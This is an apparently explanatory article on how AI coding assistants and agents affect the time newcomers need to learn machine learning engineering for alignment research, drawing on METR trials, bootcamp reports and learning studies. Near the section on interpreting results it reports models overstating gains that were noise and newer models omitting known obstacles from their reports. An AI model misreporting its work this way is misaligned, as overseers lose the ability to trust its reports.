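# AI coding assistants and the machine learning engineering barrier for newcomers to alignment research

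## What the engineering barrier was and what coding assistants changed

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they do not. Some of the work is theoretical, but much of it is empirical, and researchers write code to run experiments on models, mostly large language models. People come to the field from physics, philosophy, law, biology and software jobs, and for years the code was among the slowest things they had to learn. Since 2024, language models have taken over much of the coding.

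A "newcomer" here is anyone who starts alignment research from a field other than machine learning, from a historian who has never used a terminal to a web developer with ten years' experience. Machine learning engineering is the work of writing, running and debugging code that trains, queries or inspects models, including handling data and rented hardware. Ramp-up is the time from starting to learn until a person can run a sound experiment without close supervision.

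### The five parts of the barrier

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model gives deceptive answers. She collects 200 short product descriptions, each of which mentions one fault, and has the model answer a buyer's question about that fault. The instructions make the model a neutral adviser in one version and a salesman on commission in the other. A second model marks the answers that misstate the fault. If it marks 6 answers out of 200 in the neutral version and 24 in the sales version, she has measured a rise in the rate of misstated faults from 3% to 12%.

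The engineering in this small experiment falls into five parts:

- Language and library syntax. The experiment is a program in Python, and it calls on libraries of ready-made code such as PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building and running neural networks. Someone has to know the commands that load a model, feed it text and store what comes out.
- Hardware and infrastructure. A model of useful size needs a graphics processor (GPU), which newcomers often rent by the hour. Someone has to install the right software, fit the model into memory and save the results before the rental ends. Querying a company's model over the internet removes the GPU but brings accounts, bills and rate limits.
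- Debugging. Some errors stop the program and print a message. A silent bug lets the code finish and print a plausible but wrong result. If the program cuts every answer off after 30 words, and the salesman tends to admit the fault in the last sentence, the deception rate goes up for reasons that have nothing to do with deception.
- Experimental design. The researcher has to settle what counts as deceptive, which comparison to make and how many questions to ask. The neutral version is there because a model that misreads the description will also misstate the fault, without deceiving anyone.
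- Interpretation of results. Chance would seldom produce a gap as large as 6 against 24. But the model may have been playing a part that the instructions asked for, or the grading model may count ordinary sales talk as a lie.

Design and interpretation both depend on research judgment, the ability to choose questions, design tests and tell whether a result is believable. Many researchers call some of this "research taste". The five parts also differ in how quickly mistakes are noticed. A misspelt command fails within seconds, while a badly chosen comparison can go unnoticed until a reviewer asks about it, if anyone notices it at all.

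### The usual route before assistants

Around 2022 an outsider could expect to learn Python, then PyTorch, and then how to write a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, from scratch, meaning without loading finished layers. Nanda and Smith's list of prerequisites for mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) set as its hard exercise coding and training a tiny version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They warned that beginners would have the most trouble multiplying tensors, the arrays of numbers PyTorch works with. They also said that most of the real skill in programming was learning to search the web when stuck, because they were writing before coding assistants could answer such questions.

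Bootcamps packed the same material into a few weeks. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Habryka and Buck (2021) invited about 20 people to three weeks of intensive study. In the timetable from *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, participants write GPT-2 and BERT, another early transformer, in week two and learn ways to split one model's training across many processors in week three.

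ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator in London, built on that curriculum and became a common entry point. O'Rourke and McDougall's report on its second run in 2023 describes six weeks and at least 240 hours of work: five days on basics, eight on transformers and interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning (training by reward), four on large-scale training, and then a project. They called hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck" for a career in the field. Even before coding agents, participants who had hoped to master large-scale training complained that the course relied on existing libraries, which hid the details they needed to understand it.

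Estimates for people working alone depend heavily on where they started. 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a careers guide for software engineers, estimated that learning to implement and debug machine learning algorithms takes 200 hours or more. Its case study is Daniel Ziegler, a strong programmer who knew only basic machine learning. He studied full-time with a housemate for about six weeks, then joined OpenAI's safety team. Ziegler and his housemate rebuilt a handful of reinforcement learning algorithms, taking two to ten days on each. They spent much of their effort on debugging, which involved rereading the code for errors, logging quantities that showed whether training was behaving sensibly, and checking a reference implementation for small details such as how it normalised its inputs.

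The figures are much larger for someone starting from zero. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, a self-study plan from 2022, has seven levels, from introductory reading through Python to original experiments. At 100 to 200 hours a level, the plan takes 700 to 1,400 hours, or 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week. Its author had not yet worked as a research engineer and drew on other guides, so this is a planning estimate, not a record of how long people took. Roughly, a practised programmer faced 200 to 250 hours and a complete beginner three to six times as many, though the beginner's plan also goes further, to original research.

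These figures are out of date, but the course has changed less than one might expect. *ARENA 9.0 Call for Applicants*, for the October and November 2026 run, still asks for good Python and sets a coding assessment, and participants still build their own GPT-2. One week now goes to evaluations. Participants write a multiple-choice test for models and run it in Inspect, a library from the UK's AI Security Institute, much like a small version of the deception experiment. The course lasts four to five weeks, down from six in 2023. It would be a mistake to credit assistants with the difference, since the first MLAB, which ran before useful assistants existed, took three weeks. Alumni have gone on to engineering jobs and to MATS, a research fellowship that pairs people entering alignment and AI security with established mentors.

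### From autocomplete to several agents at once

A coding assistant is any language-model tool that writes or explains code. These tools have changed over time in which tasks they leave to the user.

Autocomplete became widely available from 2021 and suggested the next few lines as the user typed. The user still had to know what the program should look like, begin each piece of it and recognise a wrong suggestion, so the tool saved typing for people who could already program but helped others less. By 2024, editors with a built-in chat let users describe a change in plain words, accept the proposed code, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. A newcomer could now get a working script without knowing the commands, but still had to run everything and pass the results back to the assistant.

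In 2025, coding agents removed the need for a person to relay error messages to the model. An agent edits files, runs commands and acts on the results with little step-by-step instruction, so it can read an error message and try again on its own. In *How I work in ML in 2026*, Huembeli (2026), a physicist turned machine learning engineer, describes the work that is left for him. He finds a bug or thinks of a feature, works out a plan with the agent in a few exchanges, lets it run, and does some testing. He dates the real change to December 2025, when he says the agent he used became good enough that most people stopped making it ask permission for each step.

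In 2026 heavy users began to run several agents at once, which left them to divide the work and judge the results. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's data on its own staff. By mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at a time, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. A newcomer with an ordinary subscription doesn't work under those conditions, so reports from inside the large companies are a weaker guide to what newcomers can expect.

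### How much an agent can do alone

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a human programmer needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts it at 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee also points out that the tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the whole measure is undermined by the small and biased sample of people behind the human times.

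METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, though that figure is third-hand.

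Agents do worse in OpenAI's data on real work than on the benchmark. They completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. On the benchmark, a model from February, months older, had already succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person twelve hours. Naam uses similar figures from OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark badly overstates what agents can do in messy settings, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved, which could bias its figures in either direction.

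It is unclear which measure suits a newcomer better. A first experiment is small, self-contained and built on public libraries, so the coding resembles METR's tasks. But as with the work at OpenAI, no automatic scorer checks whether the result, here the deception rate, is right.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say coding assistants have lowered the barrier may mean any of three things, and they often cite evidence for one to support another.

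They may mean that people write code faster. The speed-up is the time a task takes without an assistant divided by the time it takes with one, and a timed trial can measure it for a given task and group of people.

Faster work with coding assistants does not imply that newcomers become competent sooner. Competence depends on what a person can do or explain unaided after completing a task. Huembeli says agents let him handle ROS, a notoriously awkward framework for robot software that he had never used before his current job. Yet he worries about juniors, because people learn to code by thinking code through, and watching an agent produce something that works does not replace that. He thinks people who do not know how software fits together make large mistakes at the very start of a project, and that agents are not yet good enough to repair them. If he is right, the same tool could save an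 experienced programmer weeks and leave a beginner with a project that runs but that they cannot assess. This is one practitioner's opinion, and he has no measurements to back it.

Or they may mean that more newcomers do useful research, which is the claim that matters most to the field. A shorter ramp-up helps here only to the extent that ramp-up was what held people back. ARENA expected to accept around 30 people for its latest run, and O'Rourke and McDougall noted in 2023 that jobs at the top safety labs were rare and highly competitive. Coding assistants don't create more mentors or jobs. Newcomers could also do more useful research without becoming more competent. Someone with a good question who never learns PyTorch might get a sound result from an agent, if someone involved can tell whether it is sound.

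### Which parts the assistants took over

Coding assistants now handle syntax. Huembeli barely writes code himself any more, and a newcomer no longer needs to remember a command to use it.

Coding assistants can probably handle most of the routine infrastructure too, at least for work on one rented GPU with a public model. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A first experiment rarely requires writing that code, since public libraries already provide it.

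Coding agents now do most of the debugging of crashes by reading the error message and trying again. Silent bugs produce no error message, and it is disputed whether agents reliably catch the ones they introduce.

Experimental design is also in dispute, and here the evidence against the assistants is more direct. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The deception experiment is an evaluation, so a newcomer would be asking for something similar. The article gives a likely reason, which is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which works best where a machine can check the answer, and nothing checks a research design automatically. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a related test in which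 six models each had up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. The project's maintainer thought that around 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal. However, both tests judged models by expert standards, and neither compared an agent's design with a beginner's first attempt, which might be no better.

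When interpreting their results, two of the six models in the speed test reported gains that careful checking showed to be random noise. Newer models are not obviously better at this. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation of November 2026, which found Astra and Sol more likely than their predecessor to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's researchers still rate themselves above the agents at judging code, data and promising directions, though one doubted that this would last long.

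## Estimating how much ramp-up time assistants save

Nobody seems to have measured how many weeks coding assistants take off a newcomer's ramp-up. A training programme could measure this by giving assistants to a random half of forty newcomers and timing everyone's ramp-up. But few people would now agree to learn for months without the tools, and an experienced researcher would have to judge whether each newcomer's experiment was sound. The figures that alignment programmes publish don't cover ramp-up time, and most trials of coding assistants recruited professional developers, so any estimate has to start from indirect evidence.

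### What training programmes and mentors have seen

The closest thing to a measurement comes from ARENA, which asks participants at the end of its course how long they would have needed to learn the same material on their own. The average answer was 9.4 weeks after the five-week run in January and February 2026, and 9.6 weeks after the run in May and June. If assistants were quickly making it easier to learn alone, we would expect this figure to fall.

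But the participants were guessing, and people were already using coding agents before the winter run began. The two groups also had different backgrounds. Seven people in the winter group had at least a year's experience as software engineers, compared with four in the summer group. The summer group had more people who held or were working towards doctorates, in fields including epidemiology and particle physics. The summer group thought the optional week on PyTorch and neural network basics would have taken them 2.6 weeks alone, while the winter group said 1.6. These differences in background could easily hide a real time saving from assistants.

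One summer participant said ARENA's main benefit was not faster learning but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Coding assistants supply little of either, so writing code faster may not change much for someone like this.

*Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses answers from 123 former fellows to a MATS survey, collected in the third quarter of 2025, about their jobs, funding and publications. The answers don't show how quickly the fellows became able to work alone, and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

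The most direct observation comes from Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors MATS scholars. In September 2025 he wrote that his scholars from six months earlier had been strikingly better than those from twelve months earlier, and he credited "a good chunk" of the difference to better language models. The improvement therefore happened between roughly September 2024 and March 2025, when most people still used chat assistants rather than agents.

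Nanda sees his scholars' work closely and compares people at the same stage of the same programme, so his impression deserves some weight. Still, a lot else could have changed in those six months:

- He may have had stronger applicants to choose from. Competition for places can change quickly: ARENA's applications went from about 370 to 571 between its two runs of 2026.
- He had more practice as a mentor, and the tutorials and software libraries for interpretability had improved.
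- A mentor takes only a few scholars at a time, so two or three unusually good ones would change his impression of a whole group.
- The scholars' projects may have improved more than the scholars did, because a model wrote more of the code.

In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Nanda said that he had hardly used language models in his daily work until a few months before. He also said that models are bad at expert-level work in a field but fairly good at junior-level work, which makes them useful for newcomers.

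### METR's two trials

METR has run the most careful experiments on whether AI tools save programmers time, though with people very unlike newcomers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a trial in which sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is equivalent to a speed-up factor of 0.84.

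This result probably doesn't carry over to a newcomer's first experiment. METR found that the developers' familiarity with the code and the size and age of the projects contributed to the slowdown. It said the results were consistent with large savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and a first experiment usually involves both. Practice with the tool may also matter. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points out that the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked 38% faster with it, though this is a single case.

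METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten developers from the original trial and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they did not trust the results.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
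| From August 2025, returning | 10 | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | -4% | -15% to +9% |

The central estimates for the later trial correspond to speed-ups of about 1.2x and 1.04x, and both intervals include no change. METR mainly worried that the trial had missed the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

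For example, a developer might have one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with an agent, and another that takes 4 hours either way. AI would cut his total time from 24 hours to 6. But if he keeps the long task out of the trial because he might be assigned to do it by hand, METR will measure no saving.

Developers who used agents also had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR (2026) thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers in early 2026 were saving more time than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

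One design METR is considering for future trials gives everyone the same fixed task, with or without AI. It would suit a study of newcomers better than either trial so far, because a standard first experiment is easy to specify and nobody would have worked with the code for years.

### Why self-reported speed-ups run high

People's own estimates of the time they save are much larger than what METR measured, which is a good reason not to take them at face value. Before the early-2025 trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Outside experts also predicted large savings, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* concluded that users' opinions about productivity are by no means always accurate.

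METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average, so the survey covers few people comparable to newcomers.

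METR's staff, who knew about the gap in the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work in two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's trial that spring, with different people and tasks, measured a slowdown.

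Time savings are hard to estimate partly because people do different things once they have an assistant. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes the time saved on tasks people would have done anyway, the time saved on tasks they choose because AI is available, and the increase in the value of their work. Suppose the researcher with the deception experiment has an agent build an interactive viewer for her 200 answers. She can truthfully say that building it took an hour instead of two days. But if she would otherwise have read the answers in a spreadsheet, she has not saved two days on the experiment.

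METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound because the model's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and because some of the work would not have been worth doing by hand. In a small sample from one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time.

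Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead estimated the gain from output. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa argued that coding agents alone must have at least doubled what each researcher gets done, though he did not take the figure to mean eight times as much research. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

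There is no sign yet of a newer trial that could settle the question, and in October 2026 METR's home page still featured the survey as its work on productivity. A speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times seems a reasonable guess for the coding in a small first experiment. This guess rests mostly on self-reports and METR's transcripts, neither of which came from newcomers.

### Whether beginners or experts gain more

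In the older studies, less experienced developers gained the most. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three randomised trials of an autocomplete assistant with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer. Developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers were more likely to use it and gained more from it. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 with GitHub Copilot, an early autocomplete tool.

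Experience seems to help developers use coding agents. In 2025 Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied how developers used the agent in Cursor. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, he found that developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate. Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code, but less experienced developers accepted more autocomplete suggestions.

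Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that the agent did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the problem. *Who the Agent Rewards* reports that about 15% of novice sessions met a strict test of success, compared with 28% to 33% of other sessions. When the work ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, versus 5% to 7% for everyone else.

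Both studies of agents are harder to interpret than they look. Designers in Sarkar's data accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, but they are unlikely to have been better judges of it and may have accepted more because they checked less. Anthropic's ratings reflect the expertise that people showed during the session, so some users may have looked like novices because their sessions went badly.

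Task length probably explains part of the difference between the tools. A user can usually tell at once whether a short autocomplete suggestion fits, and a beginner who would have had to look up the command saves that time. An agent may work for an hour on a vague instruction and then return changes to several files. Experience helps a user give a better instruction and notice mistakes in those changes.

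Review takes up a growing share of the work in companies. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. After introducing agents, companies produced 30% more lines of code but did not complete significantly more of their planned tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average review time rose from 7 days to 10.5. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found that gains shrank between writing code and releasing it, in a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autocomplete and two generations of agents together increased saved code changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by about 30%.

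Length and review can't be the whole explanation, though. The developers in METR's early-2025 study were highly experienced and still lost time on tasks they had cut down to an hour or two each. How fast a person works unaided also matters. Someone who has known a project for five years is hard to speed up, while a newcomer may spend an afternoon on a data-loading script that an agent writes in a minute.

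The studies also make different comparisons. Cui and colleagues compared developers who had the tool with similar developers who did not, while Sarkar and Anthropic compared people who all had the agent. A beginner might therefore save more time than an expert, relative to working without the tool, and still fail more often. No study has randomly varied task length or the amount of review, so this explanation fits the evidence but remains untested.

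A newcomer to alignment may therefore save a lot of time on code and still be poorly prepared to use an agent well. A physicist knows what a sensible measurement looks like, which should help, but she too is a novice at judging what counts as deception in a language model.

### A formula for the saving

These considerations fit into a simple formula:

new time = T × [(1 − f) + f/s] + c

T is the ramp-up time without assistants, f is the share of that time spent on implementation (writing and debugging code), s is the speed-up on that share, and c is the extra time spent checking the assistant's output. Apart from c, the formula is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

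Suppose a ramp-up takes 24 weeks at ten hours a week, or 240 hours, which is about what a practised programmer needed before assistants. Suppose also that half of that time is implementation, that an assistant makes implementation three times as fast, and that checking adds two weeks. Implementation then shrinks from 12 weeks to 4, while the other work still takes 12. With the two weeks of checking, the ramp-up takes 18 weeks, a quarter less than before. Even if implementation took no time at all, the ramp-up would last 14 weeks.

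Nobody has measured f or c for alignment newcomers, so it helps to know how much the answer depends on them. The table keeps T at 24 weeks and c at two weeks. The speed-ups in the table are the lowest estimate from METR's transcripts, the median claim in METR's survey, and the highest estimate from the transcripts.

| Share spent on implementation (f) | s = 1.5 | s = 3 | s = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
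| 0.3 | 23.6 weeks | 21.2 weeks | 19.4 weeks |
| 0.5 | 22.0 weeks | 18.0 weeks | 14.9 weeks |
| 0.7 | 20.4 weeks | 14.8 weeks | 10.5 weeks |

A web developer who already programs well probably belongs near the top of the table, and a philosopher who has never written a script probably belongs near the bottom. A complete beginner also has a much larger T. With 72 weeks, an f of 0.7, a speed-up of 3 and six weeks of checking, the ramp-up falls to about 44 weeks. This saves more than six months, but it makes the generous assumption that the beginner can learn to check the code in those six weeks.

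Checking can also cancel the saving. In the 18-week example, the assistant saves eight weeks of implementation, so a newcomer who needs eight extra weeks to check whether the code is correct saves no time overall. With a speed-up of 1.5, four extra weeks of checking would cancel the saving. METR's trial times already included the developers' own review of the code, so estimates that use those results should add only the checking beyond that review.

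f is easy to get wrong because it is coding's share of the time the work would have taken without assistants. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day in meetings and four hours coding with an agent that makes her coding four times as fast. Without the agent, the same work would have taken 20 hours, so her overall speed-up is 2.5, and coding would have taken 80% of the time rather than half. Likewise, f is 0.75 for a newcomer who now spends half her time on code at a speed-up of 3.

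The formula also assumes that assistants don't affect the rest of the ramp-up, which is doubtful. Nanda recommends having a model set comprehension questions on a paper and then criticise the answers. If such help cut the 12 weeks of other work by a quarter, the total would fall from 18 weeks to 15. But a newcomer who hands over too much work to an assistant may learn less from each experiment, a risk that Anthropic has tested in a randomised trial with software developers. If that added three weeks to the other work, the ramp-up would take 21 weeks, halving the original saving.

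## Deciding what to learn without delegating it

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026) tested this risk in a trial that measured skill formation, meaning what people could do unaided after a task. Programmers who learned a new library with an assistant knew less about it afterward than programmers who learned it without one. Newcomers may never need some of the knowledge they would miss, so this result doesn't mean they should write everything by hand.

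### What the trial found

Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers through a crowdworking platform and paid each of them $150. All had used Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. After a short warm-up without AI, they had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each second while other functions run, and then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. A random half could use an AI assistant, a chat window running GPT-4o that had access to their code and would write the full solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search.

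Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. In its 14 questions, they had to find bugs, work out what a piece of code does, or explain a concept. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because people can easily fix syntax errors by searching the web or asking a model.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about three quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010). They also finished roughly two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.391). It may have been larger without the time limit, since four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished it.

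The gap in scores was 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4 percentage points, but Shen and Tamkin describe it as 17%. Anthropic's summary of the trial gives averages of 50% and 67%, which are 17 percentage points apart, but its chart shows about 50% and 65%. Neither document explains the mismatch. The 17% can't be a relative drop, because a fall from 65% to 50% is about 23%.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but a plausible reason is that participants without the assistant ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for those who had it. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a function without waiting for its result, and people who fixed them on their own had practised what the quiz tested.

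One of the pilot studies, with 20 people, may be a better guide to newcomers than the main trial. Several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python, such as formatting text, and only 60% of that group finished both tasks in time, compared with 90% of the AI group. The AI group was significantly faster, but the gap in quiz scores was more than twice as large as in the main trial (d = 1.7). Shen and Tamkin then added hints on Python syntax because they wanted to study how people learn Trio. A philosopher who is new to programming would get stuck on the same things without such hints. She might therefore save more time with an assistant than the main trial suggests, and also learn less, though a study of 20 people is too small to estimate either effect well.

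### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | Kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
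| AI delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation then comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The group without AI averaged about 65% in about 25 minutes. The seven people who asked only about concepts therefore did as well as that group, and were slightly faster.

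The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table is not a reliable ranking of study methods. People who already understood similar libraries may have found it natural to ask about concepts. People who were lost would have hit more errors and pasted more of them into the chat, so their confusion could explain both the pasting and the low scores. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish that the patterns of use caused the scores.

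The groups are also tiny. If one of the two people in the top group had earned 11 fewer points on the quiz, the group's average would have fallen from 86% to about 66%, no better than the average of the group that asked about concepts. To find out which pattern helps, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to different ways of using the assistant and check that they followed them. Until then, the table is a source of ideas for how to study.

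In a smaller comparison, people who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as people who pasted it, and took longer. They also chose their own method, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but retyping code is probably not a useful way to learn it.

### Agents, beginners and delayed tests

The trial left out much of what newcomers do today. Participants used a chat model from 2024, worked for about an hour, and wrote no machine learning code. They took the quiz straight afterwards, so it didn't measure what they remembered a week later. They were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to study. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

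Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less of the user. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something close to this with 54 computer science students, who built a small browser game. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and with fewer faults, but did much worse on questions about their own code (d above 0.8). When everyone had to extend the game without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better, and it did worse once the researchers adjusted for its better starting code.

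Their results also give a reason to be careful with the six patterns. Agent users who asked for explanations averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, slightly below those who pasted in the task description. The highest average, 74%, came from users who phrased their requests in terms of specific code. Only six people asked for explanations, and they may have asked because they were confused. But Shen and Tamkin's high scorers included people who asked for explanations, so the two studies disagree on whether asking for them is a good sign.

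In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 students, most of them near the start of a computer science degree, three short tasks in C, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks, and the web search group scored 69%. On questions about the tasks, the ChatGPT group scored 41% against 53% immediately afterwards, and 39% against 52% two days later, so the gap stayed about the same. Some of the questions concerned details of the students' own solutions, which few people need to remember, so the scores partly measure memory of one afternoon's work.

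Other studies have found no harm, or even a benefit. In 2023 Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave novices an early code generator for introductory Python exercises. According to Bergh and Vassar, it improved the novices' work and made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants. When students took the exam without AI, the average effect of having learned with it was close to zero (−0.06 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). When they could also use AI in the exam, they did much better (0.76), so teachers can easily mistake the tool's ability for the student's.

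The most favourable result comes from outside programming. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who mostly asked for explanations and faded for those who had the model write the essay, though here too the students chose how to use AI.

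Participants' different goals may explain much of this disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main job was to learn the topic, and students on a course know that an exam is coming. Shen and Tamkin also told people about the quiz, but asked them to finish the coding as fast as possible. Balepur and colleagues did not mention the comprehension questions beforehand. A newcomer working towards a fellowship deadline is probably more like the people who were in a hurry.

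Software designed for teaching may help, but the evidence is mixed. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that users of one tutoring system improved more on new problems a week later than users of an ordinary language model or one set up as a teacher. The system's developers ran the study, which had only 54 participants. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes a study by Bassner and colleagues in which a tutor that withheld solutions and a general-purpose chatbot both raised exercise scores, but students who used either one learned no more than students who used neither.

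### Whether newcomers still need this knowledge

Someone could accept all of this and still say that the loss doesn't matter. Programmers once wrote assembly language, in which each line stands for roughly one processor instruction. Now a compiler translates more readable code into those instructions, and most programmers work without knowing assembly. On this view, Python and PyTorch are going the same way, and a newcomer who spends weeks learning to multiply tensors is learning a skill that nobody will need.

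The objection is right about part of the barrier. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect remembering the syntax of functions to matter less as coding tools spread. Their participants missed out on knowledge of Trio, which is a very small loss for someone who never uses it again.

But people can ignore a compiler's output because it is dependable. A programming language has exact rules for what each line means, so any departure from them is a bug, and a widely used compiler has thousands of users who will run into its bugs. An instruction in English leaves many choices open. Suppose the researcher with the deception experiment asks an agent for the share of sales answers that misstate the fault, and the grading model gives no usable verdict on 20 of the 200. If the agent's code counts those 20 as honest, the 24 misstatements make 12%. If it drops them, they make 13.3%. Either program does what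 she asked, and the agent might choose differently if she asked again. Since she is the only person who runs the script, no other user will notice which choice it made.

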